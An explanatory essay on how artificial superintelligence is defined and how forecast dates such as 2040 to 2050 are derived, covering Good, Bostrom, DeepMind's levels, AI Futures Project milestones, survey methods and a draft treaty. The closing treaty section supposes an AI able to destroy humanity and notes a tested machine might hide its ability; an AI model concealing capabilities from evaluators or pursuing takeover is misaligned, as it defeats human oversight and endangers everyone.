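# Artificial superintelligence and universal intelligence: how they are defined, and what the predicted dates of 2040 to 2050 rest on

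## The terms, and how to read a forecast

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical machine that far surpasses people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Researchers usually discuss it alongside artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine roughly as capable as a person across most intellectual tasks. A smaller, more mathematical literature studies universal artificial intelligence (UAI), the theoretical upper limit of what any agent could achieve. Forecasters have offered dates for machines of human ability and beyond since at least the early 1960s. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the expert survey that produced the window of 2040 to 2050, which refers to machines that match people. Respondents answered a separate question about superintelligence, which they expected later.

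### Three points on one scale

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), places AGI, ASI and UAI on a single continuum. It defines AGI as a system that performs about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks, and ASI as one that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. UAI is at the far end. Real systems can approach it but never reach it, because no computer can carry out the calculation that defines its ideal agent, AIXI.

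A system's range of skills counts as much as its level of skill on this scale. AlphaGo plays Go and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person, but neither is an ASI because each works in only one domain. Current models already beat people at many tasks and still fall short at others, so Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman in many respects when it arrives. A system's weakest skills will therefore determine when it qualifies as human-level. Genewein and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the word "super". An ASI would still face the limits of physics and computation, and the definition doesn't guarantee that it could cure ageing or upload human brains.

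In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) notes that calling a machine "more intelligent" than people assumes that intelligence is a single property that can be compared between very different systems, and that a critic might deny any such property exists. Genewein and colleagues take their scale from a formal measure, an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, but they use it loosely and do not try to specify the score at which AGI or ASI begins.

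The terms AGI and superintelligence can be useful even though their boundaries are vague. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers who climb through the cloud can't name the step at which they entered it, but nobody doubts that they passed through. Such terms are most useful when the boundary is far away and least useful near it, and Ord thinks we are now close. An article in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that existing frontier systems already count as AGI. Ord sets the bar higher but calls the matter debatable. Definitions also vary widely. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* lists 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI, so two people who disagree about a date may have different systems in mind.

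### Why superintelligence gets a date of its own

The usual reason for expecting superintelligence to follow human-level AI goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers who start with a machine that has only a small lizard's potential for intelligence. A machine with a human baby's potential would cost many times as much, and one with the baby Newton's potential would cost only slightly more than that. The engineers educate the Newton machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected "explosive" progress in science from that point.

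The shorter version that people still cite is in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which starts from a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could design better ones still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. B. V. Bowden had objected on British television that there is no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence when it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good granted that a merely human-level machine would be a poor investment, but thought that if engineers could build one at all, twice the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one. On this view, human-level AI is a stage that technology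 passes through, perhaps quickly.

Chalmers defines three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises: there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after that, and AI++ soon after that. He takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, and regards both as cautious. Good's reasoning supports the last premise but not the first, which needs its own evidence, so a reader can accept the idea of an intelligence explosion and still not know when human-level AI will arrive.

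People disagree most about how long the later steps take. A 1996 calculation by Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Chalmers, is at the fast extreme. It assumes that computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' working time, and that the designers are themselves machines running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, by which point speed would, on paper, be infinite. Physics rules out infinite speed, and Yudkowsky later dropped the argument, but the calculation shows how a feedback loop could fit a great deal of progress into a short time.

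Genewein and colleagues counter that growth in finite systems usually slows long before any such limit, following an S-shaped curve. Ord, interviewed by Rob Wiblin in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), finds an explosion credible but thinks it probably will not happen. AI research may be limited by something other than writing code, since researchers also have to choose which experiments to run and invent new architectures. Even if machines took over all of that, progress might level off as complexity rises. In 1962, Good had also allowed for a ceiling on what machines could do, though he thought it "odds on" that no ceiling existed.

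Because the gap is in dispute, careful forecasters ask about it separately. Müller and Bostrom asked their respondents to assume that human-level machines exist, and then to estimate how likely it was that machines greatly surpassing every human in most professions would follow within two years, and within thirty. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* calls this period "takeoff" and describes forecasting it as at least as important as forecasting the arrival of AGI, and far more neglected. A date for superintelligence therefore combines two uncertain quantities, the date human-level machines arrive and the length of the gap that follows. Adding the median estimates of the two gives only a rough answer, since the median of a sum is not generally the sum of the medians.

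### What a year means

A predicted year is hard to interpret without a probability. In 1962 Good offered 1978, "for what it is worth", and gave no probability. In his 1965 paper, he judged an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's collection of quotations from Good). That means a probability above 50%. The forecast turned out wrong, which counts against Good's judgement but doesn't quite refute it, because a forecaster who gives events a 60% chance should expect four in ten of them not to happen.

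Modern surveys usually ask each person for the years by which the event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. Someone who answers 2030, 2045 and 2090 sees a one in ten chance that the machine will exist by 2030, an even chance that it will exist by 2045, and a one in ten chance that it still won't exist by the end of 2090. The span from the 10% year to the 90% year is called the 80% interval. Here it covers sixty years, with 40% of the probability in the fifteen years before 2045 and another 40% in the forty-five years after it. Most AI forecasts stretch further toward later dates in this way, because the event cannot happen in the past but could always happen later.

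This lopsidedness makes the mode differ from the median, and people often confuse the two. The mode is the single most likely year, while the median is the year by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. Ord illustrates the difference in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* with a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, for AI that at least equals top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The mode was 2028, yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that the event would happen by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. The shape of this forecast is still useful, but its exact years are out of date, since Kokotajlo and colleagues moved towards earlier dates in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and slightly further in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

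In January 2026, several newspapers reported that AI Futures Project had pushed back its *AI 2027* dates. The forecasts had moved later, but, as AI Futures Project complained, the articles exaggerated the shift by comparing an old mode with newer figures of a different kind. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario came out in April 2025.

Even a correctly labelled median can mislead. Ord says that most people who hear "four years" will think of roughly three to five, when the forecaster may mean anything from next year to the middle of the century. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a mean or median is much use for decisions here. When growth is exponential or faster, small errors in the assumed rate compound, and the plausible range soon becomes much larger than the central figure.

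### Three questions to put to any date

Before comparing two forecast dates, it helps to ask which event each refers to, whose probability estimate it reflects, and what conditions it depends on.

Surveys use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for human-level AI, but they define it differently. Müller and Bostrom defined it as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) sets a much harder standard, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Its respondents were also told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so the date marks when machines could do the work, which might be years before they are used for it. In the 2026 interview, Ord lists treating "could" as "will" among the most common mistakes in reading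 forecasts.

A group's 50% year depends on how its members' forecasts are combined. The simplest method is to take the median of everyone's 50% years. Grace and colleagues instead fit a smooth probability curve to each person's answers, average the curves, and find the year in which the average crosses 50%. Suppose three experts give an event a 60%, a 50% and a 1% chance of happening by 2040. The median 50% year is 2040, but the averaged curve has reached only 37% by then and crosses 50% later, because the average reflects how low the third expert's probability is. Both methods are valid, but they answer different questions, and readers can't tell from "experts predict 2040" alone which one was used.

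Taking the mean of the years themselves is riskier. If five people answer 2035, 2040, 2045, 2060 and 2300, the median is 2045 but the mean is 2096, which is far from every answer. Müller and Bostrom's means were later than their medians for this reason, because respondents could pick any year up to 5000 but no year in the past. Respondents could also answer "never", which can't be averaged with years, and the published figures leave those answers out. If a sixth person in the example said "never", dropping that answer would keep the mean at 2096, while counting it as later than every named year would move the median from 2045 to somewhere between 2045 and 2060.

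Sometimes the probability comes from a model and is then adjusted by a person's judgement. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project expected AI that can take over a company's programming about a year and a half later than the group's model predicted, and AI that matches top experts about a year and a half earlier, because he thought the model's takeoff was too slow. Both sets of dates are legitimate, but the adjusted dates are the ones Lifland believed.

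A forecast's conditions are easily lost when people repeat it. In both surveys, respondents to the HLMI question were told to assume that human scientific activity "continues without major negative disruption", which Grace and colleagues shorten to "if science continues undisrupted". Suppose an expert thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2045 on that assumption, but also sees a 20% chance of a war or collapse that would prevent it by then. The expert's unconditional probability for 2045 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so the year when it reaches 50% is later than 2045. Grace and colleagues left the condition off a companion question about the full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. They say the omission may be one reason the FAOL date came out decades later, though they do not know the cause.

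The survey wording also leaves it unclear whether a deliberate ban on such machines would count as a disruption. Chalmers explicitly limits his predictions to what happens "absent defeaters", which include disasters, a lack of desire to build the machine, and active prevention. Someone who expects governments to ban superintelligence permanently could answer 2045 under Chalmers's condition and "never" without it.

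## Definitions that compare a machine with people

Definitions of superintelligence differ over whom the machine has to beat, at which tasks and by how much, and some also specify how fast. A machine could meet one definition years before another, so the choice of definition affects the predicted date. Definitions vary partly because they serve different purposes. The Institute for Law & AI distinguishes between defining advanced AI to build it, to study its effects on society, and to regulate it. A philosopher may only need a premise for an argument, but forecasters need a milestone whose date they can estimate with a model.

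### One machine against the cleverest person

Good's ultraintelligent machine must "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". It must therefore outperform the best individual at every intellectual activity by a wide margin, though Good gave no way to measure that margin and set no condition on speed.

A machine that excelled only at designing machines could start an intelligence explosion without surpassing people at every intellectual task. But large teams design computers, so a machine that outdid every individual engineer might still be less capable than a chip company. Running many copies of the machine could close that gap. Because teams can do more than any one person, some later authors use groups of people as the standard.

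In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds" in "many very general cognitive domains". Because the definition requires "many" domains rather than all, a machine with one poor skill can still qualify. "Current" limits the comparison to people as they were when Bostrom wrote.

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. One is speed superintelligence, which the EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* describes as able to do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. To a machine running a thousand times faster than a person, a one-second wait would feel like almost seventeen minutes. According to *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, the outside world would seem so slow that the machine might cope partly by being tiny or virtual.

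EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Such a system is best at work it can split into parts and do in parallel, and its builders can improve it by adding members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and, in the words of EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*, "qualitatively much more intelligent". It can do intellectual work that people, in practice, can't do at all.

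The forms differ in what people would need to match them. With enough time, a typical person could match a speed superintelligence, and with enough colleagues, a group could match a collective one. Neither more time nor more colleagues would let people match a quality superintelligence. The distinction also affects how soon each form could follow human-level AI. Genewein and colleagues note that with more computing power, engineers can run a program faster, copy it with everything it has learned, and pool what the copies learn. None of this requires a better design, so more hardware might be enough to turn a human-level program into a speed or collective superintelligence, while a quality superintelligence would probably need a better program.

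*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) goes further and argues that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing, because an AGI could take all three forms. That conclusion depends on defining AGI as a system whose abilities already go far beyond any human's. If AGI means a machine on the level of the median person, as it does for Genewein and colleagues, extra speed and copies don't guarantee the quality form, since a million fast copies of an ordinary mathematician might never find a proof that an exceptional one would.

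### Percentiles of skilled adults

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, uses percentiles where earlier authors had used words such as "far". It rates a system on its performance and on whether it is narrow or general. Level 2, "Competent", means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, Level 3 the 90th and Level 4 the 99th. A system at Level 5, "Superhuman", outperforms all humans. The paper calls a general system at this level an ASI and lists AlphaFold as a narrow one.

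The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. The last step on the scale, from the 99th percentile to Level 5, is larger than it looks. If a million people have a skill, ten thousand of them are still better than a machine at the 99th percentile, while none are better than a machine at Level 5. However, the definition sets no margin, so a machine that beat the best human by the smallest measurable amount would qualify. It would not meet the definitions that use the words "far" or "greatly".

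Under the definition by Morris and colleagues, an ASI doesn't have to outperform people at every task. A machine's rating reflects its minimum performance over most cognitive tasks. They decline to specify what share counts as "most", but expect it to be very high and probably below 100%. They don't require physical skills, but they include abilities that no person has, such as communicating with animals, so an ASI might have a wider range of abilities than people as well as perform better. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to having only two degrees of generality and propose five. The objection matters near the top of the scale because neither "narrow" nor "general" can describe a system that outperforms everyone at, say, 40% of tasks.

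It is hard to verify that a machine outperforms 100% of humans. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose giving people and machines the same unpublished tests of ten mental faculties, including perception, reasoning and social cognition, and reporting what percentage of people the machine outperforms on each. The highest of their three example profiles puts a machine at the 99th percentile on all ten. A stricter test would require the machine to match or beat the best person in the sample, but they note that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. If one person in a thousand is better than the machine, a random sample of 500 people has a 61% chance (0.999 to the power of 500) of including none of them, which would make the machine look unbeaten.

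A machine's percentile also depends on which people it is compared with. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, whether or not they are skilled at the task. The 99th percentile of that sample in problem solving could be well below the 99th percentile of working engineers, so two machines reported to perform at the "99th percentile" may differ greatly in ability.

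### Margins with numbers

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines two milestones for general ability. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the top human experts in virtually every kind of cognitive work. ASI exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional.

Each milestone has a hypothetical test in which the AI arrives in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. A TED-AI could then fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It does not have to do them all at once, since there might not be enough chips, but it must be able to do any 10% of them with half of the country's AI-relevant computing power. An ASI could automate the same share of jobs at its own, higher standard.

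To give "twice the gap" a meaning, AI Futures Project converts ability into standard deviations. Imagine drawing an unlimited number of people from the process that produced the real population, and let p be the fraction of them that the AI outperforms. On a bell curve, that fraction corresponds to s standard deviations above the median. An AI is an ASI when

s(ASI) − s(best human) = 2 × [s(best human) − s(median professional)].

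The median is set at zero, so s(ASI) is three times s(best human). If the best human is one in a million, that person is about 4.75 standard deviations above the median and the ASI is about 14.3. In a normal distribution, fewer than one person in 10⁴⁵ would score that high. The margin is therefore exactly defined, but nobody could confirm it by testing real people. The "median professional" is also hypothetical, because it means the median if everyone who took the SAT, a US college admissions test, had trained for the job. This keeps the standard from varying with the size and selectivity of each profession.

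*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) compares a machine with teams of experts on families of test tasks. Testers divide the machine's average lead in each family by the standard error of that lead, and a result of 2 or more might count as a win. This measures confidence that a lead exists, so a small lead can pass if there are enough tasks. Suppose the lead averages 1 point, with a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 1, so the result is 1 and the machine fails. With 400 tasks, the standard error is 0.5, so the result is 2 and the same machine passes. The scale also requires accelerating self-improvement, so a machine that beat every team but had stopped improving wouldn't count as superintelligent.

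People easily confuse TED-AI with ASI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes TED-AI as "better than" top experts and able to automate all white-collar work, which is slightly stronger than the 2025 wording. Twelve days later, *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) summarised the update's forecast for TED-AI as a prediction of superintelligence. That is reasonable by the standard of Morris and colleagues, who place a machine that beats every expert at virtually all tasks at Level 5, but AI Futures Project sets a higher bar for ASI. The label barely affects Tadepalli's argument, which is about whether TED-AI will arrive so soon, but it would mislead anyone who listed the date beside forecasts for ASI.

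### A whole research field as the standard

Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to outperform a large group of experts, not just every individual. A single ASI might run as millions of copies in parallel, as today's language models do, and this standard avoids having to decide whether those copies are one mind or many. The group can recruit from the entire human population and rely on either its best individual or a team of the ideal size. This matters for work such as writing a novel, where ten thousand authors would probably do worse than one.

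They then set a minimum: an ASI must reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and cultural resources of 2010. Such a group is about as large as a specialised research field or a big corporation. The ASI must also finish sooner, by a factor of perhaps ten or more. Against a group of 20,000, it would have to do better in about a year than the group does in 200,000 person-years of work.

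Genewein and colleagues specify 2010 because better tools, education and textbooks make people more capable, which raises the standard a machine must beat. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building one and giving it the task. If people may use any existing tool, including the best machine, they can always accept that machine's answer. They would then never do worse than the machine, and no machine could count as superhuman. Fixing the tools at an early date prevents people from using the machine they are being compared with. Genewein and colleagues add that their 2010 group couldn't get round the test by building an ASI within its ten years.

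Other authors set the human baseline differently. AI Futures Project fixes it at the present day. Burnell and colleagues would give people access to the same external tools as the machine. Morris and colleagues leave open whether people may use tools, including AI, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. They argue for comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative. This comparison is useful to someone deciding whether to use the car now, but it suits a lasting definition less well because better safety aids could lower the rating of a car that hadn't changed.

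Because the date is fixed at 2010, nobody can assemble the group, so any verdict near the threshold will rest on a guess about what the group would have achieved. The closest real evidence comes from problems that were open in 2010 and that large research communities failed to solve over the following decade.

Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, which needs no date. It counts a system as an ASI if it performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of people. They rejected it partly because the bar could be much higher, since people assisted by AI might keep adding something useful long after machines had overtaken every unaided organisation. Suppose a large organisation scores 60 on some test, the machine scores 90, and the two together score 97. The machine far outscores the organisation, but people are not obsolete because they still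 add 7 points.

They also object that the definition wrongly suggests people would have nothing left to do. Even if people could add no cognitive work, someone would still have to use the ASI to produce things that people find useful and worthwhile. A different name might prevent that misunderstanding, but it wouldn't make the definition any easier to meet.

Genewein and colleagues accept that a machine that matches experts across a broad range of tasks but doesn't surpass them would arguably also be a form of superintelligence. It would fall between their AGI and their ASI, roughly where TED-AI is.

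*Keep the Future Human* (2023) defines superintelligence by intellectual feats that no person or group of people can perform. It sets the minimum at a large number of well-coordinated AGIs, each much more capable than the top human expert and running at 100 times human speed. That speed isn't directly comparable with the factor of ten in *From AGI to ASI*, which refers to how much sooner the whole task is finished. A machine that thinks 100 times faster than a person may still have to wait for a chemical reaction or a clinical trial.

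### The definitions side by side

The table shows separately which people the machine has to outperform and by how much, because a definition can be strict about one and lenient about the other.

| Definition | Standard of comparison | Range of tasks | Margin | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, ultraintelligent machine | The cleverest person | All intellectual activities | "Far" | Not specified |
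| Bostrom, superintelligence in general | The best current human minds | Many very general domains | "Greatly" | Not specified |
| Bostrom, speed form | A typical person | Whatever a typical mind can do | None beyond speed | Much faster |
| Bostrom, collective form | Any current cognitive system | Many very general domains | "Vastly" | Not specified |
| Bostrom, quality form | A typical person, for speed; people in general, for ability | Includes tasks people can't do in practice | Much more intelligent in kind | At least human speed |
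| Morris and colleagues, ASI | Every person | Most cognitive tasks | Any lead | Not specified |
| AI Futures Project, TED-AI | Top experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks; 95% of US remote jobs in the test | None; equality is enough | No separate condition |
| AI Futures Project, ASI | The best humans | As for TED-AI | Twice the gap between the best human and the median professional | No separate condition |
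| *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* | Teams of experts | All tested families of tasks | Statistically significant lead | Not specified |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Any person or group | Intellectual feats | Beyond what any group can do | AGIs at 100 times human speed, as a minimum |
| Genewein and colleagues, ASI | Tens of thousands of experts working for ten years with 2010 technology | Virtually all tasks and domains | Reliably better | About ten times faster, or more |

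### A 2026 model against the definitions

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is a useful test case because it has a score on real paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark that gives AI agents paid freelance projects and counts how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025.

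The mathematical results come from several systems. Genewein and colleagues list OpenAI's proof that a solution to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can become infinite in finite time. They also list hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated in one batch, many with proofs in Lean, which a computer can check. Suppose, generously, that a single model had produced all these results and matched Fable 5.2's score on the index. If this combined model fails a definition, Fable 5.2 fails it too.

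The combined model could reasonably be rated Level 5 on the scale of Morris and colleagues, but only as a narrow system. In parts of research mathematics it has done what no person had managed, much as AlphaFold did with proteins. To be an ASI it would have to outperform everyone at most cognitive tasks, and its freelance work falls far short of that. A model as good as a typical professional should match or beat the human result at least half the time, so 41.3% suggests that the combined model is slightly less able than a typical professional.

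The model comes closest to meeting Bostrom's general definition. That definition doesn't require success in every domain, so poor freelance work doesn't by itself disqualify the model. It is doubtful whether the model meets the requirement of "many very general cognitive domains". Mathematics is a large domain, but the model would need a comparable lead over the best people in several others.

Current models also come close to meeting the speed form, because its standard is a typical person and most people couldn't complete these freelance projects at all. However, Genewein and colleagues judge that the models are not yet general enough to match the median person, and a machine must match a mind before it can be a faster version of it. The models also lack the breadth that the collective form requires. The mathematics is some evidence for the quality form, but people may have been able to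 find a proof that nobody had yet found.

The model fails TED-AI because it cannot automate 95% of remote jobs, but it is hard to judge from the index how far short it falls. A project is only part of a job. If a job consists of ten kinds of task, and the model has an independent 90% chance of being able to do each, it has only a 35% chance of being able to do the whole job (0.9 to the power of 10). But the hypothetical test allows three months of preparation with a large company's resources, which would probably raise the model's score. A model that fails TED-AI also fails the AI Futures Project's ASI milestone, which covers the same share of jobs at a higher standard.

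The model does not meet Good's definition, which requires a machine to surpass every person at all intellectual activities. Professionals did better than the model on 58.7% of the freelance projects.

Mathematics is also where the model comes closest to meeting the definition of Genewein and colleagues. Mathematicians had studied blow-up in fluid equations since long before 2010, so on this problem the model may have outdone what a research field could achieve in ten years with 2010 technology. The real field, however, never worked as one coordinated group. The definition also requires a system to win reliably at virtually all tasks, and the model loses to individual professionals more often than not. For the same reason, it does not qualify under *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* or *Keep the Future Human*.

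A much higher score on the index would not reverse most of these verdicts. The index counts a tie as a success and compares the model with the professional who did the project, who may not be among the best in the field. Even a score of 100% would show only that the model is at least as good as freelancers on projects of this kind. Showing that it outperforms top experts or a large organisation would require harder tests.

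## Objections to human comparison, and definitions made for treaties and politics

Some critics think that comparing machines with people is the wrong way to define superintelligence, however good the test. Lawmakers and treaty drafters need wording that an inspector or a court could apply before anyone has built a superintelligent machine.

### Uneven abilities

Machines overtake people one skill at a time, often in a surprising order. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that computers struggle with things people find easy, such as walking, and do well at things people find hard, such as chess. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) explains the paradox by evolution. Our ancestors had to move about to survive, so walking comes naturally to us, but their survival did not depend on skills like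 chess. If machines master each skill in a different year, there may be no single moment at which they surpass people.

The best reply is that there is still a date despite the unevenness, but it depends on how many exceptions a definition allows. Suppose that ten skills matter equally, and that machines overtake people at the first in 2024 and at one more every three years. A definition that requires machines to lead in "most" skills is met in 2039, when they lead in six. One that requires 90% is met in 2048, and Good's, which requires all of them, is met in 2051.

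This reply is weaker if machines never master some skill. Good's definition would then never be met, while the date for "most" skills would stay the same. The three-year spacing might also shrink if AI research were among the early skills, because machines could use it to master the remaining ones quickly.

### One quantity or many

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). "1000x smarter" makes literal sense only on a scale with a true zero, like the scales for length and weight. IQ has no true zero because it only measures where a person stands relative to other people, so someone with an IQ of 160 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 80.

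Intelligence may not be a single quantity. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is the main reason for summing up human ability in one number. This pattern need not hold for machines, since a chess engine can beat every grandmaster without being able to read a sentence.

Suppose machine A scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in negotiation, while machine B scores 60 and 70. Both average 65, so which one is judged more intelligent depends on which skill is given more weight. But a machine C that scores 95 and 85 beats both under any weighting.

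A definition that requires a lead at every task, or nearly every task, therefore does not need a single quantity. Good's definition survives the objection for this reason, and the definition from Genewein and colleagues mostly does too. However, such a definition shows only that C is ahead, not by how much overall. The objection applies more strongly to definitions that specify an overall margin, such as the AI Futures Project's "twice the gap" between the best human and the median professional.

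Chalmers has a different reply, which defends the argument for an intelligence explosion rather than the word "intelligence". The explosion requires only one ability that helps machines build successors with more of that ability. The conclusion still matters if other abilities that people care about tend to increase with it. Skill at designing AI is the obvious candidate, but it is an open question whether political judgement, for example, would improve with it.

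### Ordinary intelligence with better equipment

Some critics argue that "superintelligence" is a misleading name for familiar kinds of thinking done with better equipment. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips switch billions of times. Computers can also store more information than people can and copy it to other machines. These critics add that a machine shares our kind of understanding if it can explain its answers to a patient person, and that if it could never explain them, it is hard to see why anyone should call them intelligent.

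The dilemma does not account for the difference between finding an answer and following it. A student can learn in an afternoon a proof that took mathematicians centuries to find. A machine might produce a thousand proofs that people could check but would not have found.

The objection also doesn't affect two of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. He defines the speed and collective forms by better equipment, so only the quality form is in doubt. The practical effects could be large even if each step of a machine's thinking were of a familiar kind. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a person could do ten years of human thinking in less than four days.

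If the critics are right, the dangers should be more familiar. A system that pursues the wrong objective does more harm when it acts quickly and controls more, but engineers can study that fault in existing systems.

### People as a poor yardstick

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, object to using human intelligence as the standard. People usually call human intelligence "general" either because an educated adult can do many different things or because people can specialise in any task they choose. Goldfeder and colleagues think both arguments are circular, because people define generality by what humans do and then conclude that humans are general.

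Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time. Programmers can now fairly easily write a program that plays far better than he does. On this view, Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and humans are bad at it. Other animals can do things that people can't do well, such as finding their way by echo.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They hold that a brain is general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues instead consider what a brain can learn in a lifetime. They answer that people never have enough time, memory or data, and so can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

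A stronger defence of measuring machines against humans is that the measure doesn't have to be objective. Whether a machine can replace a lawyer or outmanoeuvre a government depends on how it compares with lawyers and governments, not on how far all of them fall short of the best possible performance.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" (SAI) as the field's goal. An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. They measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills, an approach they describe as closest to that of the AI researcher François Chollet.

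The proposal comes from a survey of existing definitions, which Goldfeder and colleagues sort by two choices. The first is whether a system must perform tasks straight away or only learn them. The second is which tasks count: all tasks, all important tasks, all tasks people can do, or only the important tasks people can do. SAI requires learning and covers all important tasks.

Goldfeder and colleagues set three conditions for a useful definition. It must set an achievable goal, be consistent, and provide a clear way to measure progress. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Goldfeder and colleagues think this definition fails the measurement condition, because testers would have to check an ever-growing list of tasks.

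Measuring how fast systems learn could reverse their ranking. For example, system A might perform at expert level on every task in a test but need a year to learn a new one, while system B starts below expert level on every task but can reach it on any of them in a week. A would rank higher on a performance test, but B would rank higher on SAI's measure. B might well be more useful in a job that keeps changing.

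SAI has its own problems. Its standard is still partly human, since an SAI must be able to exceed people at anything they can do. It also sets no minimum learning speed, so a system that needed forty years to learn plumbing could still qualify, and nobody could forecast a date for SAI without first choosing a limit. Prior knowledge makes learning speed harder to measure, because a system that already knows Spanish will learn Portuguese faster. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave "useful" undefined, and suggest that others might define it by economic value or social agreement.

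Some critics doubt that one system should try to do everything. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best for every problem, and argue that a system that divides limited energy among endless tasks has almost none for each. They therefore expect a system that only folds proteins to do it better than one that also does laundry. But the theorem covers every possible problem, including those with no pattern to learn, and the tasks people care about share a lot of structure.

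Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that a broad system could match a specialist if it had specialised parts. Some models already send each query to a different subset of their parameters. A system that built or called on a specialist for every task could meet both their definition and the one by Genewein and colleagues. SAI would then be one way to build an ASI rather than a competing idea.

### A treaty definition based on catastrophe

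*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its introduction describes ASI in the usual way, as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. But the treaty text defines ASI as any AI with enough superhuman cognitive ability that "it could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

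This wording suits a treaty because it names the outcome the parties want to prevent. A developer couldn't escape the ban by pointing to a weakness such as poor novel writing, and the ban would apply whether the system's power came from better thinking or better equipment. A machine that could only predict the shapes of proteins would not count as an ASI, even if it outperformed everyone at that task.

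The drawback is that nobody can test for the ability safely. A full test would have to let the machine try, and if it succeeded, it would kill everyone. Testers could measure parts of the ability separately, such as breaking into computers or planning over long periods, but they would have to guess how the parts combine. A machine that failed a test might still have the ability, since it might have hidden it or lacked tools that it could get elsewhere.

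The ability also depends on the world around the system. Suppose a system could destroy humanity in 2030 by releasing a virus, but by 2035 governments can detect and stop any new virus within days. The same system might then no longer meet the definition, even though it had not changed.

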